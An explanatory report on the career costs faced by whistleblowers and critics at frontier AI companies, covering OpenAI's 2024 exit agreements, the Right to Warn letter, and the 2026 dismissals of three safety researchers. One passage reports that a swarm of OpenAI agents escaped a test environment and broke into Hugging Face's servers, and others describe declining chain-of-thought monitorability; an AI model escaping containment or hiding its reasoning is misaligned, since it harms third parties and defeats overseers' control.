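# The career costs of whistleblowing and public criticism at frontier AI companies

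## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their insiders, meaning current and former employees and contractors with non-public knowledge of the work, are often the first to learn that a model behaves dangerously or that managers have cut a safety test short. Insiders who report such problems or criticise their company in public may lose money, their jobs, friends or later work in a small industry, and may be sued. Some of these consequences are documented and others are mostly feared. In one unusually well-documented case, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told departing employees until May 2024 that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company.

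Outsiders can test the models a company releases, but they cannot see its unreleased models, internal test results, or internal debates over whether a launch is safe. In 2022, for instance, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in Bing in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model, as Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan recounted in a 2024 letter to OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied the test, and changed its account only after a former OpenAI employee had reported it and journalists had pressed the company about it.

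Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who could act on it, inside or outside the company. A researcher who privately emails the board about a skipped safety test is whistleblowing. Speaking out means criticising a company in public, with or without confidential information, so it includes a former employee's opinion piece based on already published facts. The law treats some reports, mainly those to authorities, as protected disclosures, which means an employer may not retaliate against the person who made them, for example through dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit. Public criticism has much less legal protection.

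### Secrecy, criticism and equity

Confidentiality agreements, which forbid sharing a company's non-public information, are standard in the technology industry. AI companies have good reasons to use them, since they have trade secrets to protect from rivals and some details about their models could help people misuse them. A nondisparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even using public information. A former employee who said that OpenAI's published safety commitments are too weak would breach a nondisparagement clause but not a confidentiality agreement.

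OpenAI's clause got its force from equity, a share in the company that employees receive as part of their pay. Employees earn equity over time, and the part they have already earned is "vested". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had worked there for four months and that stock vests only after six, so he left with none. By contrast, someone who leaves after several years may hold most of their wealth in vested shares. Fortune (2026) reported that stock-based pay at OpenAI averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025.

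Shares in a private company are also hard to sell. A Google employee can sell stock on any trading day, but in 2024 an OpenAI employee had to wait for a tender offer, when the company let current and former staff sell their shares and decided who could take part.

### What a departing employee had to sign

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) publicly described the exit agreement on 17 May 2024, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. A former employee who signed it could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their life, or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. The ban on acknowledging the agreement mattered about as much as the ban on criticism, because the public could not tell whether former employees were silent because they were content or because they had signed. It also left current staff with no easy way to learn what they would be asked to sign when they left.

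The terms attached to the equity, which were in place well before anyone resigned, required a departing holder to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose the equity. Lawyers normally use that phrase for a waiver in which the parties give up legal claims against each other, and an employee who read the terms carefully could reasonably have expected nothing more. The document OpenAI produced at the exit was also called a general release, but it added the lifelong nondisparagement clause, a confidentiality clause covering the document itself, and further terms on arbitration, soliciting the company's staff and "noninterference".

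Each side in a contract normally gives the other something of value, which lawyers call consideration, and severance pay is a typical example. OpenAI offered departing employees the right to keep equity they already owned, Vox reported on 22 May in a second article by Piper, which drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Piper consulted, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

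OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. In two cases Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to read them, and a representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing could affect their equity.

Most departing employees signed. When one refused the first version and went to a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new papers and threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers if he did not sign, though he would keep his shares. For a shareholder in a private company, this is nearly as bad as losing the shares, because he would have no way to sell them. The founding documents of the company that held OpenAI's equity also allowed management to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it had dismissed, and to choose at its own discretion who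 could sell.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly in building AI systems generally smarter than people. His vested equity was worth nearly $2 million. By his rough estimate, that was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

He described what followed in a public statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in full in *OpenAI #8*. He understood from the paperwork and his exchanges with the company that he would lose the equity after 60 days if he did not sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise the company later was worth more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical and could not sign. The company accepted this, and he left.

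In the end he did not lose the money. His equity was restored after the press reports, as Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who represented him without charge, later wrote. But the threat had been explicit, and he had believed that refusing would cost him most of what he owned. Refusing also did not leave him free to speak fully, because he was still bound by a confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. He could say that OpenAI was reckless, but he could not publish the internal facts that had led him to think so.

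### Altman's account and the signatures

Piper's first article came out in the same week that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. The two had led its team for the safety of future, more capable systems. A day after the article, Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied on social media that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said he had not known of it, and apologised. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

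The leaked papers make it hard to accept Altman's claim that he did not know about the clauses. Kwon had signed a separation letter that told leavers, in plain language, to sign a release within 60 days in order to keep their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret nondisclosure agreement. Altman himself had signed the equity company's founding documents, which included clauses on taking back shares and blocking sales, on 10 April 2023. Executives sometimes sign long documents without reading them closely, so his signature does not prove that he knew. But when Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge, OpenAI gave no direct answer.

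There is less evidence against Altman's other claim, that nobody lost vested equity. Neither of Piper's articles identifies anyone whose shares OpenAI permanently cancelled.

On 23 May the company wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that it also promised to drop the clause from its exit papers and to release former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also agreed not to disparage the employee. There is a case for leaving mutual clauses in place, since both sides benefited, but the people able to negotiate them tend to be senior. Piper listed Sutskever among them and thought Anthropic's leaders, several of whom had come from OpenAI, probably belonged there too.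 The exception probably covered few people, though they may have been the ones who knew the most.

The wording of OpenAI's release emails varied, and Mowshowitz collected several versions. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, quoted one saying that the company "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, received an email that did release him from the nondisparagement term, but he noticed that he might still be barred from admitting the term had existed. He said nothing in public until he had asked for and received permission. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and went on to found the AI evaluation group METR, pointed out that the original agreement required both parties to sign any change, so the legal standing of an email was unclear. Piper was nonetheless confident that OpenAI had retracted the contract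 widely. All of the half dozen or so former employees she had spoken to before the release later told her that they were free of it.

### How an unused threat can silence people

OpenAI never took back anyone's shares, but this is weak evidence about whether the threat worked. If every departing employee signs and then keeps quiet, the company has nobody to punish. A fully effective threat would therefore lead to no cancelled shares, just as a threat nobody meant to carry out would.

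Suppose a departing employee holds $2 million in equity and thinks there is a 5 percent chance of losing it over a critical post. Her expected loss is $100,000, for a post that few people may read. If the equity is most of her family's wealth, she will probably weigh the risk more heavily than that figure suggests. If 5 percent is far too high, she will have trouble finding out, because the former colleagues who could tell her are not allowed to mention the agreement. The term "chilling effect" usually describes employees falling silent after seeing what happened to a colleague. At OpenAI, a letter about equity could silence employees before any colleague had been penalized.

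It is harder to say how much silence the agreements caused. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety outside the company, had wondered why so few employees explained what was going on when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023. He had attributed this to social pressure, but after the revelations he thought the agreements were probably the bigger factor. Barnes, who had signed, said in her testimony that she could not recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions. She had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. In her experience, other things did more to discourage criticism of AI companies: ordinary confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power to weaken a research collaboration or make life harder for a critic's colleagues, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. However, she had sold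 all her OpenAI shares in 2023, so she had less to fear than most by the time of the scandal.

Former employees who still held shares remained worried after the apology. According to CNBC reporting quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI had let current employees sell up to $10 million in at least two earlier tender offers, but former employees only $2 million. One former employee wrote to ask whether the company would ever exclude people from a tender offer, and under what circumstances, and had not received an answer when CNBC spoke to him. OpenAI had told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. This assurance covered the price but did not address the threat in the second set of exit papers, which was that former employees might not be able to take part at all.

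### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By Time's count, eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, all of them from OpenAI, including all four signatories who still worked there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The anonymity is good evidence that the OpenAI staff feared retaliation, but it doesn't show how the company would have treated them.

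The signatories' central argument was that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Jacob Hilton, one of the former OpenAI employees who signed, gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of voluntary rules for testing its models for dangerous capabilities. If the team in charge got too little time to do the tests properly, the company would have broken a promise but perhaps no law, and an employee who noticed could turn only to the company itself. The signatories added that AI companies had weak duties to share information about such risks with governments, and none to share it with the public.

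They asked the companies to commit to four things:

1. To make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". The phrase is wide enough to cover a ban on selling shares as well as their cancellation.
2. To set up a process for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation, under an anonymity that the employees could verify.
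3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which employees may raise concerns with those same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process existed, the signatories accepted, employees should try it first. Until then they should remain free to go to the public.

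Most of the argument was over the letter's fourth demand. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist but thought the letter was a serious mistake. He wrote that confidential information from a frontier AI company can be dangerous in itself, and that the demand would in effect let safety staff disclose it whenever they judged it right to do so. He also feared losing an arrangement he valued, in which company leaders had long tolerated, and even supported, their employees' public worry about AI risk as long as nobody leaked. If people began to leak, he thought, product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to the meetings where they could do some good.

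Amanda Askell of Anthropic doubted the last point because of her own experience. Colleagues had included her in launch discussions, knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, another signatory, replied that the aim was to get companies to build a proper channel, with disclosure as the fallback if they did not. Mowshowitz, a critic of OpenAI's management, supported the first three demands but thought the fourth went too far as written. He wanted whistleblowers to be protected from lawsuits and from being shut out of later jobs, but accepted that they might be fired.

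Achiam's "carte blanche" overstates what the signatories asked for, since they put the internal process first. But they never defined an "adequate" process or said who would decide when it had failed. In practice, employees would often judge both for themselves, which is close to what Achiam objected to.

Critics also complained that the signatories had disclosed very little. The technology newsletter Platformer titled its article *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The letter contains no dangerous test result and no account of a particular decision. The signatories write in it that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns to anyone but the companies. This is a fair reply and fits Kokotajlo's position exactly, but readers cannot check it, because people with no grave secret would write the same letter. Nanda said that he had nothing to warn about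 at his current or former employer. He signed because he thought any company trying to build such powerful systems should guarantee the right to warn before it was needed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Google declined to comment.

### The complaint to the SEC and the senators' letters

Four weeks later, on 1 July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, to press for an investigation into whether the exit agreements broke federal law. They had already filed a complaint with the SEC. *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported both the letter and the complaint.

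The complaint was narrower than the open letter and concerned the right to report to a regulator. An SEC rule protects that right against restrictive contracts, in private companies as well as listed ones. According to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024), the lawyers alleged that OpenAI's agreements contained nondisparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC, required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, required them to keep the agreements secret, and made them give up the financial rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers. The lawyers wanted OpenAI fined even if it had since corrected its contracts. They had a precedent, since in 2015 the SEC penalised the engineering contractor KBR over a confidentiality statement even though KBR had agreed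 to correct it.

According to the Press Herald (2024), OpenAI responded that it had already removed the nondisparagement terms from its departure process and that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. Removing those terms addresses only one of the four alleged faults.

Members of Congress then tried to find out what had changed. On 22 July five U.S. senators, led by Brian Schatz, asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent nondisparagement agreements. NDTV reported that Kwon made this pledge on 31 July, with exceptions. Within days a company spokesperson said OpenAI had "voided" the provisions for all current and former employees, which does not quite match a pledge with exceptions. On 1 August Senator Charles Grassley (2024) asked for the revised contracts. He also asked how many employees had requested OpenAI's permission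 to speak to federal authorities, and how many it had refused. A week later Warren and Trahan asked which document would prevail if the new employee handbook, which bans retaliation, conflicted with an employee's contract.

As far as is publicly known, the SEC has neither penalised nor cleared OpenAI over the agreements. OpenAI itself made the changes on record. It announced the main ones in the week after Piper's first article, before the open letter was published and the lawyers wrote to the SEC.

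## Dismissals over confidential information and the dispute about motive

The motive for a dismissal is harder to establish than the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements, which journalists could show because they had the documents. Few managers would write down that they are firing someone for criticism, and the employee usually hears only the company's stated reason. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, a safety executive in January 2026 and three safety researchers that autumn. All five had pressed the company over safety, security or what its products should be allowed to do. OpenAI cited misconduct in each case, and all five dispute its account.

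### Why motive is hard to prove

Safety researchers work with confidential information every day. Someone testing whether an unreleased model hides its reasoning has to know how the company built it, and someone seeking advice from an outside specialist has to describe part of the problem. Rules on "sensitive information" tend to be broad, so many ordinary conversations could count as a breach under a strict reading.

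Suppose that 80 of a company's 100 safety researchers break some information rule in a given year, most of them trivially. If a manager wants to get rid of one outspoken researcher and orders a search of her messages, there is about a four in five chance of finding a breach. The breach would be real, but she would have kept her job if she had spoken up less. Employment lawyers call using a breach this way as the reason for a dismissal a pretext. To tell a pretext from an honest dismissal, an outsider would need to know why the company searched her messages in particular, and whether colleagues who did the same thing kept their jobs.

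Timing is weak evidence of why a company dismissed a safety researcher, because raising concerns is part of the job and almost any dismissal will come soon after one. A researcher who did leak confidential information also has good reason to say that the company is punishing her for her views.

Neither side can easily publish its evidence. A company can hardly prove that an employee leaked a model design without describing the design, and the former employee may breach a confidentiality agreement by publishing the messages that would clear her.

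### From the Hugging Face incident to the phone checks

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI, and Korbak and Balesni dealt regularly with people outside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI then let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate for six days. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

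Both men also studied chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Monitorability was getting worse in OpenAI's newest models, the Astra class, and Balesni was trying to get rival companies to commit to preserving it. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni published after their dismissal, he did this in discussion with board members and top executives. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing" for a slowdown that would let safety work catch up. That July, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that adopted the term.

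Some technical details of the model Astra were both a trade secret and a matter of public concern. On 1 September the technology news site The Information published an article about a secret technique behind Astra, which reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. In questions dated 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI how "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", two of the technical changes to Astra, would affect oversight of its agents.

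OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source. In September, its security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on the encrypted messaging app Signal, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The team reportedly found chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, that used disappearing messages. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, says all three researchers had such chats, while Free Press Journal mentions only "some of them".

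A company with trade secrets can reasonably object when its staff discuss work with outsiders in disappearing messages, which leave no record. But many people who care about privacy use the setting by habit, and nobody can tell from a deleted message whether someone shared a secret.

The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals on 1 October. Free Press Journal gives that as the date of the dismissals, but it may be only the day the story came out. Korbak and colleagues, whose letter appeared on Thursday 8 October, wrote only that OpenAI had fired them "last week". That places the dismissals between Monday 28 September and Thursday 1 October, when the news broke. According to Korbak, OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over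 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

### What OpenAI and the researchers say

In its first statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". They replied a week later with their letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. On 9 October, the company answered that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes an internal memo, which OpenAI also gave to journalists, in which an unnamed research leader told staff that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

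The two sides disagree about whether there were clear rules to break. OpenAI says there were, and told NPR that all three had broken them more than once. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along. They also wrote that Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood at the time, and that Balesni had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI could partly settle this without revealing any secrets by quoting the rules and saying when it adopted them, but it has not done so publicly.

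The accounts also conflict over METR. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini, but it told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that at least some of it did concern that work. METR, which presumably knows what Korbak sent it, declined to comment.

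The three flatly deny being the source of the leak to The Information that started the inquiry, and they say the article damaged their own efforts to agree limits between companies. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of talking to the press. Reports differ on what they allegedly shared. Free Press Journal refers to details of internal model designs, while Bloomberg, as cited in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The researchers deny passing on confidential information, but Balesni evidently did send edited materials outside the company. He and the security team could disagree in good faith about whether an edited document was still sensitive.

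Wang's case is different because OpenAI told her she was dismissed for opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and the IT department did not remove it when she asked, after she no longer needed it. She said the executive's messages appeared mixed in with her own, and that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes. If her account is complete, dismissal was a very harsh response, which makes it more plausible that the stated reason was a pretext. OpenAI may know of more serious misconduct, but it has not described any.

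The reported reason for the inquiry, a leak to the press, was legitimate, but it does little to explain why suspicion fell on these three. They were known for their work on monitorability, the subject of the article, so an honest investigator would have looked at them early, but so would a manager who was tired of hearing about monitorability.

### The letter from Congress

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers", as Constantin reported. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They gave Altman until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions, and asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

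When the news broke, Casar called the dismissals "outrageous" and wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. Nobody outside the company could know at the time what the researchers had shared. Nolan reported that Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, withheld judgment for that reason, though he doubted that the law protects disclosures to private safety groups at all.

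As far as is publicly known, by early December 2026 OpenAI had not answered the lawmakers, the three had not sued, and no court or agency had made a finding on the dismissals. A letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel a reply. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI around the time of the dismissals, but as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. The public therefore still does not know what information left the company, which rule its transfer broke, or whether other employees did the same and kept their jobs.

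### Two earlier dismissals

In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. They relied on one person with knowledge of the situation and could not establish what the two men were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on the safety of advanced systems and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman five months earlier.

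Aschenbrenner later said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had refused to sign the staff letter demanding the board's resignation and had written a memo about what he considered OpenAI's very poor security. He said the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document that he had shared with three outside researchers. He also said OpenAI told him that the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than giving him a warning. OpenAI says the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. Mowshowitz cautioned readers that they were hearing only Aschenbrenner's side, but noted that OpenAI had not replied to it after more than a week.

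The public evidence that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner this about the memo is his own recollection. If OpenAI did say this, it amounts to an admission, and none of the three researchers dismissed in 2026 has reported anything as explicit.

The executive OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had opposed "adult mode", a planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Outsiders are even less able to judge this case than the leak cases, because the relevant records are personnel files, which a company has good reason to keep private.

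One would expect a run of disputes like this if OpenAI punishes its internal critics. One would expect roughly the same if safety staff talk to outsiders more than other engineers do and so break information rules more often, although that would not explain the executive's case. Knowing how OpenAI treats product staff who share similar material would help distinguish these explanations, but the company has not published anything that would allow the comparison.

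### The case for strict confidentiality

OpenAI has good reason to fear the theft of its secrets. A competitor can copy a technique that improves models for far less than it cost to discover, and a foreign government may want it too. In 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a sensitive meeting room, a case that Free Press Journal discussed alongside the dismissals. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. A company that fears such spying will naturally be strict about unrecorded conversations, and some of its critics would want it to be. Aschenbrenner, for example, complained that OpenAI guarded its secrets badly.

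Balesni's work shows how difficult it is to decide what researchers should be allowed to share outside their company. Companies cannot agree to avoid unmonitorable designs without discussing which designs they mean, and the people who can best explain the danger are those who know their own employer's plans. OpenAI could require a manager to approve each document before it goes out and to keep a copy. This would slow the work down, but it would protect researchers by letting them prove later what they had sent and who had approved it.

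These arguments justify keeping the disputed material from the public. They are a much weaker justification for refusing Korbak a written explanation, since he already knows whatever he told METR.

### The chilling effect on colleagues

Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been normal until the week before. Wang warned on X that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

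This is secondhand evidence from people with a stake in the dispute. A survey of OpenAI's staff, or accounts from several current employees of concerns they had kept quiet about, would be much stronger. The company's memo to staff offers modest support, because managers would have had less reason to reassure them if nobody had seemed worried.

People have complained of a chill at OpenAI before. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AI as capable as people, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. Such control over publication can silence people without anyone being punished. Any chill did not stop 394 employees from signing the petition in July 2026. According to New York Times reporting that the House Democrats cited, two employees also warned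 executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. However, all of this happened before the autumn dismissals, and signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is safer than messaging an outside researcher alone.

The dismissals have probably discouraged informal contact with outside evaluators. Three people lost their jobs, at least two of them after such contact, and their colleagues cannot tell which conversation or document was the problem. There is much less evidence that people have stopped disagreeing openly inside the company.

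Uncertainty about the rules probably makes this worse. An employee who knows that she may discuss test results with METR but not model architecture can keep discussing test results. If she doesn't know what is allowed, the safe choice is to discuss neither. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Publishing such rules would make the remaining staff safer even if all three dismissals were justified.

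## Blacklisting and social costs when few companies hire

A researcher who studies how the most capable models reason can do that work at perhaps five or six companies, while an accountant who criticises her employer can apply to thousands of other firms. Economists use the term labour-market concentration for the degree to which a few employers account for the jobs open to a given kind of worker. Blacklisting does more harm in a concentrated market. It happens when other employers refuse to hire someone because of what that person said or disclosed, whether or not those employers coordinate. Insiders have good reason to fear it, but there is no well-documented public case of a frontier AI company turning someone down for criticising a competitor.

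### Few employers in a small field

Startups add fewer real alternative employers than their number suggests. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025 but lost much of its founding team within months. Kahn and Goldman (2026) explain in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* that such companies struggle to match the cash pay of Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and have far less computing power to offer researchers.

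Nonprofits, universities and governments pay even less. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, advertised research posts in 2025 at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, far below OpenAI's average of $1.5 million in stock alone. Outside evaluators also need a company's permission to study an unreleased model, so a critic who joins them may still depend on her old employer's goodwill.

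The field is also small enough that most candidates have a former colleague at most employers. According to the letter by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had worked elsewhere in the field before joining the company. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Jasmine Wang had led a team at the AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni had helped found the testing organisation Apollo Research. They had also started a position paper on monitorability that involved people from across the industry.

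Personal connections between companies help people find work, but they also let a hiring manager ask a friend at the candidate's old company what happened. The candidate doesn't hear the answer. California forbids employers from using false statements to keep a former employee from getting work, but the candidate would have to learn about the statements before she could invoke the law. According to NPR, Wang wrote that people at OpenAI were hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit the three researchers. OpenAI disputes the researchers' account of their dismissals.

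OpenAI's public accusation may harm the people accused more than any rumour would. A manager who would never punish criticism might still hesitate to hire someone accused of mishandling secrets.

The scarcity of top researchers also helps some critics. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for the very best researchers drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, which gave those researchers great leverage. If a company rejects one of them for criticising a competitor, she can still join another competitor. Most staff have much less leverage.

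### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose every employer in a researcher's field would hire her if she kept quiet, but each has an independent 0.8 probability of refusing her if she criticises her company in public. With five employers, the chance that all of them refuse her after she speaks out is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. With fifty, it is 0.8^50, or about 0.001 percent, so she would almost certainly find a job.

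Employers may also copy one another. In the extreme case, one company decides and the other four copy it, so the chance that all five refuse is the chance that the first one does, 80 percent. If they copy half the time and decide independently the other half, the chance is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.33, or about 56 percent.

If all of them refuse, she takes a nonprofit job that pays $1 million a year less. Her expected loss is that gap multiplied by the chance of refusal:

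| Employers | How they decide | Chance that all refuse | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Independently | 0.001% | $14 |
| 5 | Independently | 33% | $330,000 |
| 5 | Copying half the time | 56% | $560,000 |
| 5 or 50 | Always copying | 80% | $800,000 |

Cutting the number of independent employers from fifty to five raises her risk by about 33 percentage points. If those five always copy each other, her risk rises by another 47 points. Imitation therefore matters at least as much here as the number of employers, and if employers always copy each other, she is no safer with fifty than with one.

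Employers can copy each other's hiring decisions without agreeing to. A manager who has never read the researcher's post may hear that another company rejected her and take that as a sign of a problem. The results also depend heavily on the 0.8 probability of refusal, which is invented. If each employer refuses with a probability of 0.5, five independent employers all refuse only about 3 percent of the time.

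### What the critics did next

Jan Leike's career is the best evidence against blacklisting. When he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He announced his move to Anthropic later that month, and Fortune (2024) noted that he was working there that August. Anthropic's founders had themselves left OpenAI and presented their company as the more careful one, so his criticism may have helped him. His case shows that frontier companies do not automatically refuse to hire someone who has attacked one of them. It is weaker evidence about how they would treat someone who calls the whole industry reckless.

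Other critics built careers outside the frontier companies. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published the widely read scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for advanced AI, left in October 2024, saying he wanted to publish more freely. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed over an alleged leak, started an investment firm that managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025.

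These are good outcomes, but we can't tell from them whether a frontier company would have hired any of the three men. None is known to have applied, and Kokotajlo had little reason to, given why he left OpenAI.

As of early December 2026, no public report names a new employer for Korbak, Balesni or Wang, but two months is too short to conclude much from that. More time has passed since Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell in February 2021. She co-led its AI ethics team and had publicly criticised its treatment of her colleague Timnit Gebru. Google accused her of moving confidential documents out of the company. She joined Hugging Face later that year, so the accusation did not end her career in AI, though Hugging Face was not a direct substitute for a frontier company.

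Barret Zoph's case shows that an accusation can matter little when a company wants to hire someone. In January 2026 Murati told staff at Thinking Machines that the company had dismissed Zoph, one of its co-founders, for "unethical conduct". OpenAI announced the same day that it was hiring him. An unnamed source told Wired that Zoph had shared confidential information with competitors, but Wired could not verify the claim. Kahn and Goldman cite Bloomberg reporting that Fidji Simo, the executive he was to report to, told staff in a memo that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics.

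OpenAI hired Zoph despite Thinking Machines' complaint about him, but he was not a critic. He had worked at OpenAI before, so its managers could judge him themselves, and by Simo's account they had been discussing his return for weeks. Hiring him and two colleagues also weakened a competitor. A critic brings a different risk, because a manager has to consider whether she will write about her new employer too. Although Zoph's case is good evidence that companies will overlook a rival's complaint about a valuable recruit, it is weak evidence that they will overlook a habit of public criticism.

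### The people missing from the record

Nearly everyone in these examples had a public reputation, savings or wealthy backers before the dispute. A junior engineer who is turned down for a job usually gets a form letter. She cannot tell whether the company rejected her because of her public criticism, a weak interview or a hiring freeze, and no journalist will investigate.

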